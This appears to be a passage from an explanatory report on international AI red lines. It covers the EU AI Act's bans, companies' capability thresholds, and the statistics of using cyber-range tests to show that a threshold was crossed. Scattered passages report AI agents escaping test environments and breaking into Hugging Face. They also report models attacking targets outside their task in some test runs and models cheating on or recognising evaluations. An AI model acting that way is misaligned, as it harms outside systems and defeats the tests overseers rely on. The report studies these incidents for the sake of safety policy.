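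The call itself doesn't name any specific red line. Its organisers offer ten examples, but say that the campaign endorses none in particular and that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions. Six of the examples are limits on use:

- giving AI control over nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving people into thinking that an AI system is human
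- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

The organisers describe the other four as limits on behaviour. They cover the uncontrolled release of dangerous cyber-attack agents, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without permission, and systems that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of them. But these examples limit capability, because they forbid developers to build or release systems that can do certain things. An inspector enforcing them would have to test the system rather than wait for it to misbehave. The cyber example forbids only "uncontrolled" release, so it might not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra with restrictions.

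The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They take this as a sign of agreement about what is unacceptable. This is fairly weak evidence, as people who attend workshops on AI red lines probably already share many concerns.

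The organisers also note that governments have already accepted some limits. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither commitment carries a penalty, but both show that rival governments can agree on a limit when it is narrow enough.

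#### What had come of it by December 2026?

The organisers suggested two ways to meet the deadline. The General Assembly could pass a resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement launching talks on a treaty. Neither appears in reports of the main meetings that autumn.

Governments moved some way towards common rules. In September, Stanciuc reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, argued for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

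In November President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Security. Developers that joined promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. By a summit in Barbados later that month, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

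At that summit the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). That timetable would take them well past the campaign's deadline. At the close of the summit he asked them only to "begin discussions". A framework for managing risks might also contain no outright bans.

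The United States is the largest obstacle to an agreement. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). With a few weeks left, the deadline looks almost certain to pass without an agreement. Support for mandatory testing has grown since the campaign began, but the summer's security incidents gave governments reasons to want it apart from the campaign.

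### What EU law forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025, according to Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025). The law firms Hogan Lovells, in *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), and Taylor Wessing, in a 2025 guide, summarise these bans and their exceptions. The training site Lilly Tech Systems covers the biometric rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, added the last two bans in the table.

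| Practice | What the Act forbids | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only to techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Taking advantage of someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Applies only where significant harm results or is likely |
| Social scoring | Scoring people in ways that lead to unfavourable treatment | Treatment must be disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the original context |
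| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime | Applies only when profiling is the sole basis |
| Face databases | Building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or surveillance cameras | Targeted collection falls outside the ban |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
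| Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade-union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Lawful labelling of datasets and some police uses |
| Live biometric identification | Police use of systems such as live facial recognition in public places | Searches for victims or missing people, prevention of serious and imminent threats, and locating suspects of certain serious crimes, with prior authorisation |
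| Intimate imagery | Generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person | The person's explicit consent; edits that make the material no more revealing or explicit |
| Child sexual abuse material | Generating or altering such material | Activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations |

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For breaking the rules on high-risk AI, the figures are €15 million and 3%, according to Taylor Wessing.

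Some of these bans are not red lines in the strict sense. The rule on live facial recognition lets police use the technology when the benefit is large enough, for example to find a missing child. This exception may well be good policy, but it makes the rule harder to check, because an inspector has to know why the police used the system as well as whether they used it.

None of the ten bans mentions biological weapons, cyber attack or self-replication. The Act's separate duties on models with systemic risk cover such dangers but set no limit on a model's abilities. The EU's binding red lines therefore cover little of what UK AISI has put most of its effort into measuring.

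#### The bans added in December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed that the bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. ("Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.) The amending law is dated 8 July, less than five months earlier, which is fairly quick for EU legislation.

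The bans prohibit companies from selling or releasing a system intended to make the forbidden material. They also prohibit supplying a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Users break the law only if they try to make the material, so someone who uses a poorly protected system for holiday pictures is not breaking it.

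Companies may still develop systems that are technically able to produce the material, but they must have safeguards that keep up with the best current practice. These must demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The preamble also lists legitimate safety testing among the activities that national law may permit under the ban on child abuse material. Otherwise, testers could break the law by checking a system's safeguards.

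The Act defines intimate imagery narrowly. Its preamble excludes partly nude images that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so an ordinary bikini picture would probably be lawful under the Act, although other laws might still apply. Lawmakers acted after the Grok chatbot briefly let people make sexualised images of real people, including a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

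National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the bans. On the first day, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on the bans were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

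The early signs were poor, though one day is too short to judge a law. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a *Politico* report relayed by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia were 15 months late in appointing the authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act, and appointments in 11 other countries were temporary.

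### The thresholds companies promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, 12 companies had published such policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not.

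METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Nine included conditions for halting a planned release, and eight for halting development. The most common thresholds concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Companies describe similar dangers in different ways. In the versions that METR compared, the policies set these thresholds for biological and other weapons:

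| Company | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons and use them |
| OpenAI, "High" | It gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention |
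| Google DeepMind | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | It enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or helps design much more damaging new ones |

A model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's, because the companies assume different users and different amounts of harm. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave companies a lot of room for judgement. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as a way to stay flexible while the science is still developing. xAI and Magic rely more on test scores, which are easier for outsiders to check but may not measure the danger as well.

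Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. They may also consider how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached. However, the code sets no upper limit common to all companies, and it doesn't stop them from adding another tier each time a model reaches the highest one.

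A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The state can enforce the framework, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

#### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

The Anthropic policy that METR examined contained conditions for halting development, but Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

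A condition like this makes the promise much weaker, and a limit that depends on what competitors do is not a red line. Anthropic would be most likely to need a pause during a close race, when it would be under pressure to release a model before the safeguards were ready, but the new policy lets it continue in that situation. The company's reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one developer may put a less careful competitor in the lead.

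#### OpenAI reaches "Critical" and releases the model

OpenAI kept the threshold in its cyber policy, and one of its models later reached it. The Global Call's organisers had cited the policy as an example of a company putting red lines into practice, because it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a critical standard.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters. When OpenAI released the model in September, it planned to give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

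This is consistent with a policy that allows work to continue once the safeguards are good enough. The threshold also led OpenAI to stop some work and keep the most dangerous abilities from most customers. The weakness is that OpenAI judged its own safeguards while having a strong commercial interest in releasing the model.

### Is a threshold that triggers safeguards a red line?

The texts differ in what they forbid and in whether anyone can enforce them.

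| Text | Who stands behind it | What it forbids | Binding? | Kind of red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | 193 states | Social scoring and mass surveillance | No | Prohibited uses |
| Beijing statement (2024) | Scientists from China, the US and elsewhere | Five abilities or actions, including self-copying and serious cyber attack | No | Mostly capability; one prohibited behaviour |
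| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Severe risks above each company's own thresholds, unless mitigated | No | Mostly capability thresholds |
| US–China agreement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Two presidents | AI control of nuclear weapons | No penalty | Prohibited use |
| AI Act, Article 5 (2024, extended in 2026) | EU | Ten practices | Yes, with fines | Prohibited uses, and supply of some systems |
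| World Economic Forum list | Members of an expert council | Nine behaviours | No | Prohibited behaviours |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | No common limit; each company defines risk tiers | Voluntary | Capability thresholds |
| Global Call (2025) | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | No fixed list; ten examples | No | All three |
| Paris Call (2026) | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | No outright ban; promises of disclosure and ways to interrupt models | No penalties announced | None |

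Most company thresholds are not red lines under the strict definition, because a company could cross every threshold it has published and still comply with its own policy.

But this definition would also exclude some limits that most people would call red lines. The EU's new ban on intimate imagery similarly allows companies to supply general image generators with the dangerous ability if the safeguards are adequate. A rule against releasing that ability without adequate safeguards can still be absolute, because no benefit excuses breaking it.

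The important difference is who decides whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Under the AI Act, a regulator or a court can disagree with the company and impose a fine. Under OpenAI's policy, the company judges its own safeguards, and under Anthropic's new policy, Anthropic can sometimes proceed without adequate safeguards. A threshold therefore seems to deserve the name "red line" if the developer has to stop when its safeguards are inadequate, and if someone outside the company can make that judgment.

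Some dangers may need a stricter rule. If a model could copy itself widely and resist shutdown, it's unclear what safeguards would be adequate, and a mistake could be impossible to correct. The Beijing scientists' limits on ability make most sense for cases like this, and less for cyber attacks, where defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

### The case against red lines

#### They are too vague

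The Beijing statement forbids "unduly" increasing power and "substantially" helping to design weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about what those words mean. The rule on self-improvement, which requires human approval and assistance, is also hard to apply because developers already use AI models to help build new ones. A company could claim to comply by having a person approve every change without understanding it.

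Supporters of the Global Call reply that governments should agree on the principle and let experts settle the definitions. Leaving the definitions for later helped them assemble a broad coalition, but the definitions are the hardest part. Two governments might both support a ban on AI systems that assist with biological weapons, then discover that one meant to ban any useful advice and the other only complete instructions.

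The EU's rules on intimate imagery suggest that lawmakers can reduce vagueness by narrowing what a rule covers. They specify which body parts count, what "realistic" means, and which edits are allowed. That should help companies and courts, but it also leaves out images that many victims would find humiliating. Legislators could accept a similar trade-off for dangerous capabilities by choosing a narrow limit that a tester can check. Even then, it may be unclear whether a test really shows that a model has crossed the limit.

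#### They will soon be out of date

In March 2024 the Beijing scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyber attacks by itself. About two and a half years later, OpenAI was selling access to Astra, a model it had rated "Critical" for cyber attack. If that rating is right, Astra has probably crossed that red line, and no authority was responsible for responding.

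One reply is that red lines can change. The Beijing scientists called their list incomplete and planned to add to it. The EU has to keep Article 5 under review, and has now shown that it can add a ban within months. But limits that can be updated can also be weakened. Anthropic, for example, removed a promise to stop when it revised its policy. Revisions are more trustworthy when they are made by someone other than the company that benefits from them.

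Limits on use should also need revising less often than limits on capability. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons makes as much sense for a very powerful model as for a weak one. But a limit on how well a model can attack computer networks needs new tests, and perhaps a new threshold, whenever models or defences improve.

#### They help competitors who ignore them

A company or country that stops at a red line may lose customers or military advantage to one that doesn't. Anthropic's new policy cites this as a reason not to pause. Trump made a similar choice for the United States when he told the UN General Assembly that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

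The campaigners agree that competition is a problem and see it as the main reason for an international agreement. If every developer faces the same limit, nobody gains by crossing it. They propose a treaty, national laws to apply it, and an international body to verify compliance, in which they think the institutes' Network could play a part. In principle, this answers the objection about competition, but only if the United States and China join, because most leading developers are there.

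The organisers of the Global Call cite several historical precedents. The strongest is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, a much weaker example because it had no verification system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. AI models are easier to copy and hide than chemical stockpiles, so compliance with AI red lines would probably be harder to verify.

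The organisers note that smaller countries agreed to ban landmines without the largest military powers. A similar AI treaty couldn't directly stop an American or Chinese company from building a dangerous model at home, but it could restrict where the company sells the model. The Beijing scientists proposed making access to global markets depend on compliance, and Macron told the Barbados summit that access should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Such conditions would give a coalition of large markets some power over foreign developers, provided its members were willing to go without the newest models when a company refused to comply.

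## Can a test show that a red line has been crossed?

Testers can't measure whether a model has crossed the Beijing scientists' red line on cyber attack as it stands, because it doesn't define how much damage is serious or specify the defences that the attacker has to beat. Someone first has to turn it into a task with a score. A test can then often show that a model has crossed the line, but rarely that it hasn't.

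### From a sentence to a measurement

The table gives a worked example of one possible red line, a ban on AI systems that can attack a well-defended company network without human help. The numbers are illustrative, and no government has adopted them.

| Step | Example | Scientific or political? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Criminals with little skill use AI to shut down hospitals and large companies | Political |
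| Name the ability it requires | Taking over a well-defended network without human help, given only a goal | Mostly scientific |
| Choose an indicator task | Gaining administrative control of five simulated networks built to a published security standard | Scientific |
| Set a level | One confirmed success in 60 attempts, with up to $1,000 of computing for each | Political, with scientific advice |
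| Add a safety margin | Also count a success on a version of the networks with one important protection removed | Both |
| Fix the response in advance | No release until an outside body has judged the safeguards adequate | Political |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how the forum's members, AI developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already plan for cyber attacks. They first identify the worst outcomes, often by looking at past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. They then write a detailed scenario covering the attacker, the weakness exploited, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Specialists can estimate how much damage an attack would do, but they have no special authority to decide how much a country should accept.

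Specialists name the ability by looking for the stage where an attacker would fail without AI. The forum found that most developers worry about two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing a whole attack without people. The example uses the second because a cyber range can measure it directly. This step still involves some political judgement because someone has to decide which attackers matter most. The forum notes that company policies generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

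A rule could limit the computing power used in training or the probability of harm, instead of a model's abilities. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The probability of harm is closer to what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The forum reports that limits on ability have become the most common compromise, and it suggests using computing power to decide which models need a closer look.

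UK AISI's Zero Energy range is close to the indicator task in the table. The model had to recover the stored password data of one administrator account, so success was easy to check. According to Help Net Security, the model was given only that objective. A rule would need several such networks, because a model might happen to be good at attacking just one.

The level is hard to choose. A model that succeeds only once in 60 attempts may still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which a criminal gang could afford if the target were valuable enough. But a very strict level would hinder defenders, who use the same ability to find weaknesses in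 their own networks.

Governments should also fix the response before anyone sees the results. Afterwards, they may not want to hold back a national champion.

### What counts as a hardened target?

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows that a result can depend heavily on one undefined word, in this case "hardened". Under the company's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber attack if it can find unknown flaws in many "hardened" critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened" targets when given only a general goal.

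In September 2026 OpenAI described the evidence behind its rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

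OpenAI judged that these results together put Astra over the threshold. Its announcement cites no cutoff score set in advance. The judgement may well be right, but an outsider can't reproduce it by comparing Astra's results with a cutoff.

Irregular, an outside tester, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". If OpenAI's policy refers to fully hardened targets, this finding counts against the rating. In December, according to CursDeGuvernare, UK AISI found that the way both Astra models behaved on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's rating.

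These findings could all be correct. Irregular may have chosen tougher targets, or OpenAI may have given the model better tools. But nobody can say which result is decisive, because the industry has no shared definition of a hardened system. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges limited agreement even on what counts as "best practice" in security.

Meta's policy is more specific. One of its thresholds is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as full security updates and multi-factor authentication. Zero Energy would not strictly meet this description, because its machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards and its testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details. A developer whose model had taken over a similar network could therefore argue that the model was still below the threshold.

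A usable red line would need a list of the protections a test network must have, including the date of its security updates. An institute could publish this list and keep the network itself secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on it. The list would need regular revision as defences improved, but the work would be worthwhile because the list would make the rule's meaning clear.

### What ten attempts can establish

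The earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, the easier of UK AISI's ranges. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%, but a model with a rather different true rate could easily produce the same result.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The table uses the Wilson method, which works fairly well for small samples. In rows where a model never succeeded, the table instead gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

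| Successes | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to about 26% |
| 3 of 10 | About 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | About 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | About 76% to 100% |
| 0 of 60 | Up to about 5% |
| 0 of 299 | Just under 1% |

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier checkpoint's rate, but this difference doesn't establish that the model had improved. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of results, gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

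This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good, because ten attempts with each are too few to tell. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference. TechInformed reports that the most capable closed models on The Last Ones had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. That difference is too small to rank the models after so few attempts.

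Large differences are easier to establish. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate there is very probably above three-quarters. This evidence is strong enough to show that it could solve the range reliably.

#### How many failures are enough?

A run of failures is less informative than it seems. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 25% of the time has about a 5.6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten straight failures can't rule out a 25% success rate with 95% confidence.

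To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, testers need at least 299 failures and no successes, because 299 is the smallest n for which (0.99)ⁿ is less than 0.05. Dividing three by the number of failures gives a rough upper limit on the rate, about 1% for 300 failures and 5% for 60.

A government can afford to run 299 attempts. They would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, or about $128,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median of $429. Failed attempts may cost more, since a model that never finishes can use up its whole budget. Testers can run many attempts at once, so the testing needn't take months.

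But these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the task represents what a real attacker would face. Both assumptions are often wrong. If a broken tool stops the model every time, 299 failures contain no more information than one. The error in Zero Energy's router instead made every attempt easier. In either case, repeating the test narrows the interval without making the estimate more accurate.

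All twelve attempts were also made on one network, Zero Energy, so the interval of 76% to 100% applies to that network and not to British companies in general. UK AISI built Zero Energy as a small network with no cloud services or real users. To estimate how many companies a model could break into, testers would need many networks that resembled real ones. Even then, an average could be misleading, because criminals can choose their targets and will look for the company with the weakest defences.

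The illustrative rule in the table therefore spreads its 60 attempts across five networks. If a model failed every time, the testers could put its average success rate on those networks below about 5%, but they still couldn't be confident about how it would do on a sixth network.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A single success can show that a model has an ability, provided the testers check how it succeeded. Even many failures cannot prove that the model lacks the ability, because someone else may succeed with the same model by giving it better tools, further training or more time.

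Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of capability (a lower bound), but current methods can't show that it has no more than that (an upper bound). They give the example of an early test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them at first. When other researchers gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

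Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding computers instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. On 28 September, UK AISI published results from a different simulation, in which Astra completed attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. OpenAI's result was accurate for its own test but a poor predictor of Astra's behaviour in another setting.

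A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, or get its score by exploiting a flaw in the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that this can, in the worst case, invalidate the result.

How much the missing upper bound matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, testers only have to be better than those people at drawing out its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, think this is feasible when the attackers are amateurs. It is much harder when they are hostile states, which have more money and expertise. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, because attackers can then train and modify it too.

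If the worry is that a model will act against people's wishes, testers need to know everything it could do by itself, including things they never thought to ask for. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that today's methods can establish this even in principle. That claim may be too strong, since researchers are trying to detect hidden abilities by looking inside models, but no institute has shown that it can do this reliably for a frontier model.

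The burden of proof matters because tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a rule forbids releasing only models shown to have the ability, a dangerous model could get through when testers run out of time or ideas before finding it. Requiring proof that a model lacks the ability would, if taken literally, stop every model.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that early results for Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and it began to tighten security at once. It concluded 25 days later that the model had reached that level. Waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker protection for most of August. But a rule based on "cannot rule out" has to specify how much evidence triggers it, or companies will interpret it to suit themselves. The Frontier Model Forum says its members have yet to determine how much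 evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### How to reduce the uncertainty

Testers can start by letting the model use more computing power, which makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. But this can't make up for bad tools or a task that doesn't resemble the danger.

#### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for abilities that the testers failed to draw out. In the example, a model that beats a slightly weaker network counts as having crossed the line, because better tools might soon let it beat the full version.

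It is hard to know how large the margin should be. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a recent test of 18 models by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm. Claude Mythos scored 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13, but pairing Sonnet 5 with inexpensive attack software undermined the ranking. A margin based on small differences in score would not have allowed for this.

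Institutes could measure such gains on past models and base the margin on the larger ones. UK AISI's published protocol for elicitation experiments could help. But past gains may not predict future ones, and a margin large enough to cover GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100% would make almost any model look dangerous. The choice between missing some dangerous models and holding back some harmless ones is political, though statistics can clarify it.

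#### Several independent testers

A second team may notice a flaw that the first missed, or find a better way to use the model. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, so the teams' results shouldn't be averaged or put to a vote. If one team gets the model to take over the network and two others fail, the model can do it, provided the success was genuine. The other teams should check this, for example by reading the transcript and repeating the attempt.

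Testers may be less independent than they seem. Irregular has tested OpenAI's models and has also worked with UK AISI on research into computing budgets. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the year's escapes from test environments, which involved more than one developer. Expert firms naturally have many clients, and this doesn't mean that their work is poor, but teams that rely on the same firm or software may all make the same mistake.

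Independent testers also need access to models. The American request in September delayed British testing of new models for more than two weeks, when a second opinion would have been most useful. The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 was easier to arrange because anyone would soon be able to download the model.

#### Safety cases

Some industries must prove a level of safety that no test could establish directly. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the shortcut above, a manufacturer relying on flight tests alone would need about three billion hours without a failure to show this. Engineers instead combine tests with calculations and what they know about each part.

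A safety case builds the same kind of argument for an AI system. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. For the red line in the example, such an argument might run as follows:

1. The model failed all 60 attempts on the five networks.
2. The testers drew out as much of its ability as a criminal group could.
3. Most real networks that matter are at least as hard to attack.
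4. Nobody can remove the model from the developer's control and improve it.

Setting the argument out lets a critic attack each claim separately. The second claim is usually the weakest, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart give. The third is doubtful for Zero Energy, because Britain's cyber-defence agency thinks many real networks may be less secure. The fourth could never hold for an open-weight model.

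Once a model has a dangerous ability, as Astra does, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent harm. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters, monitoring and limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities to stop the other 8.5%. A safety case should include evidence that these protections don't all fail in the same circumstances.

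A safety case can still be wrong, and it can make a weak conclusion look rigorous. The developer usually writes it and knows much more about the model than the reader does. A safety case is useful mainly when an outside reviewer has the time, information and access to test its claims, and the authority to reject it.

#### Early-warning levels

An early-warning level is set below the red line, and a developer has to prepare once a model reaches it. Testers look for an ability that should appear before the forbidden one. For instance, a model that can take over a weakly defended network may soon be able to take over a strong one. Finding the earlier ability gives the developer time to improve its security and the institute time to build a harder test.

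Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways an early warning can fail. The gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so that a model gains both before the next test. Or the same improvement may produce both abilities at once, which would leave no warning.

In April 2026, a model completed The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra, released about five months later, solved Zero Energy. OpenAI first applied its own early-warning level, "High", to a released model's cyber abilities in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra "Critical". Both times, the warning came first, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each release. This is encouraging, but two examples from the same field in the same year can't show that warnings will always come in time.

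Five to seven months is also a short time for a government. It would be enough to carry out an existing plan, but rarely enough to write a law. UK AISI didn't expect the second result. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete told *The Guardian*, as Engadget reported. If the institute that built the test misjudged the gap, early-warning levels should be set well below the line, and testers should check models often, including during training. For a model that might act against its developer, a test just before release could come too late, because the developer may already have been using it internally for months.

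### Should the institutes set the limits?

Someone has to choose the level at which a score becomes unacceptable. UK AISI and its counterparts understand the tests better than anyone else in government, so there is a reasonable case for letting them choose.

Politicians tend to write broad principles, such as Burnham's demand that humans always retain control. If no public body turns a principle into a testable threshold, developers will do it themselves, as OpenAI did for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the vague wording of developers' thresholds may make companies hard to compare. An institute could apply the same threshold to every company. When models improved, it could also revise the threshold within weeks, whereas a legislature might take years.

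However, where to set the threshold depends on how much risk people should accept in return for a model's benefits. A hospital that needs help finding flaws in its network and a bank that fears an attack may reasonably disagree about this. Expertise in testing doesn't settle such disagreements, and voters can't remove an institute's staff if they dislike the threshold it sets.

If institutes set the limits themselves, their testing could also suffer. Most institutes rely on companies to share their models, and a company might be less willing to share a model if the testers could declare it unacceptable. An institute might also favour limits it already knows how to test. It would then set a precise red line for cyber attacks but none for loss of human control, which is harder to measure and possibly more dangerous. And once it had set a limit, it would have a reason to defend it when new evidence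 suggested the limit was wrong.

In Britain, a limit set by the institute would currently have little force, because developers could ignore it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers in October 2026 that they should not release a system if they can't adequately control its risks. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed out that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

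The work is probably best divided as in the table. The institute would choose the task, estimate the uncertainty and explain what different levels would mean in practice. It might tell ministers that at one level a gang with $20,000 could probably take over a typical company, and that at another only a state could. Ministers or legislators would choose the level and fix the response before the results came in. Another body should be able to check the institute's work, since a mistake could let a dangerous model through or cost a company a lot of money.

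UK AISI may already be moving some way towards this. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, advising companies on what they should do as well as describing what their models can do. It can give such advice without claiming the right to forbid anything.

Ministers might never choose a level, because any number they pick will upset someone. In that case, the institute could test models against companies' own thresholds and publish whether it agrees with each company's conclusion. This would need no new legal authority, but it would still depend on access. The Zero Energy results provided a similar check for OpenAI's "Critical" level, but only after OpenAI had released the first Astra model.

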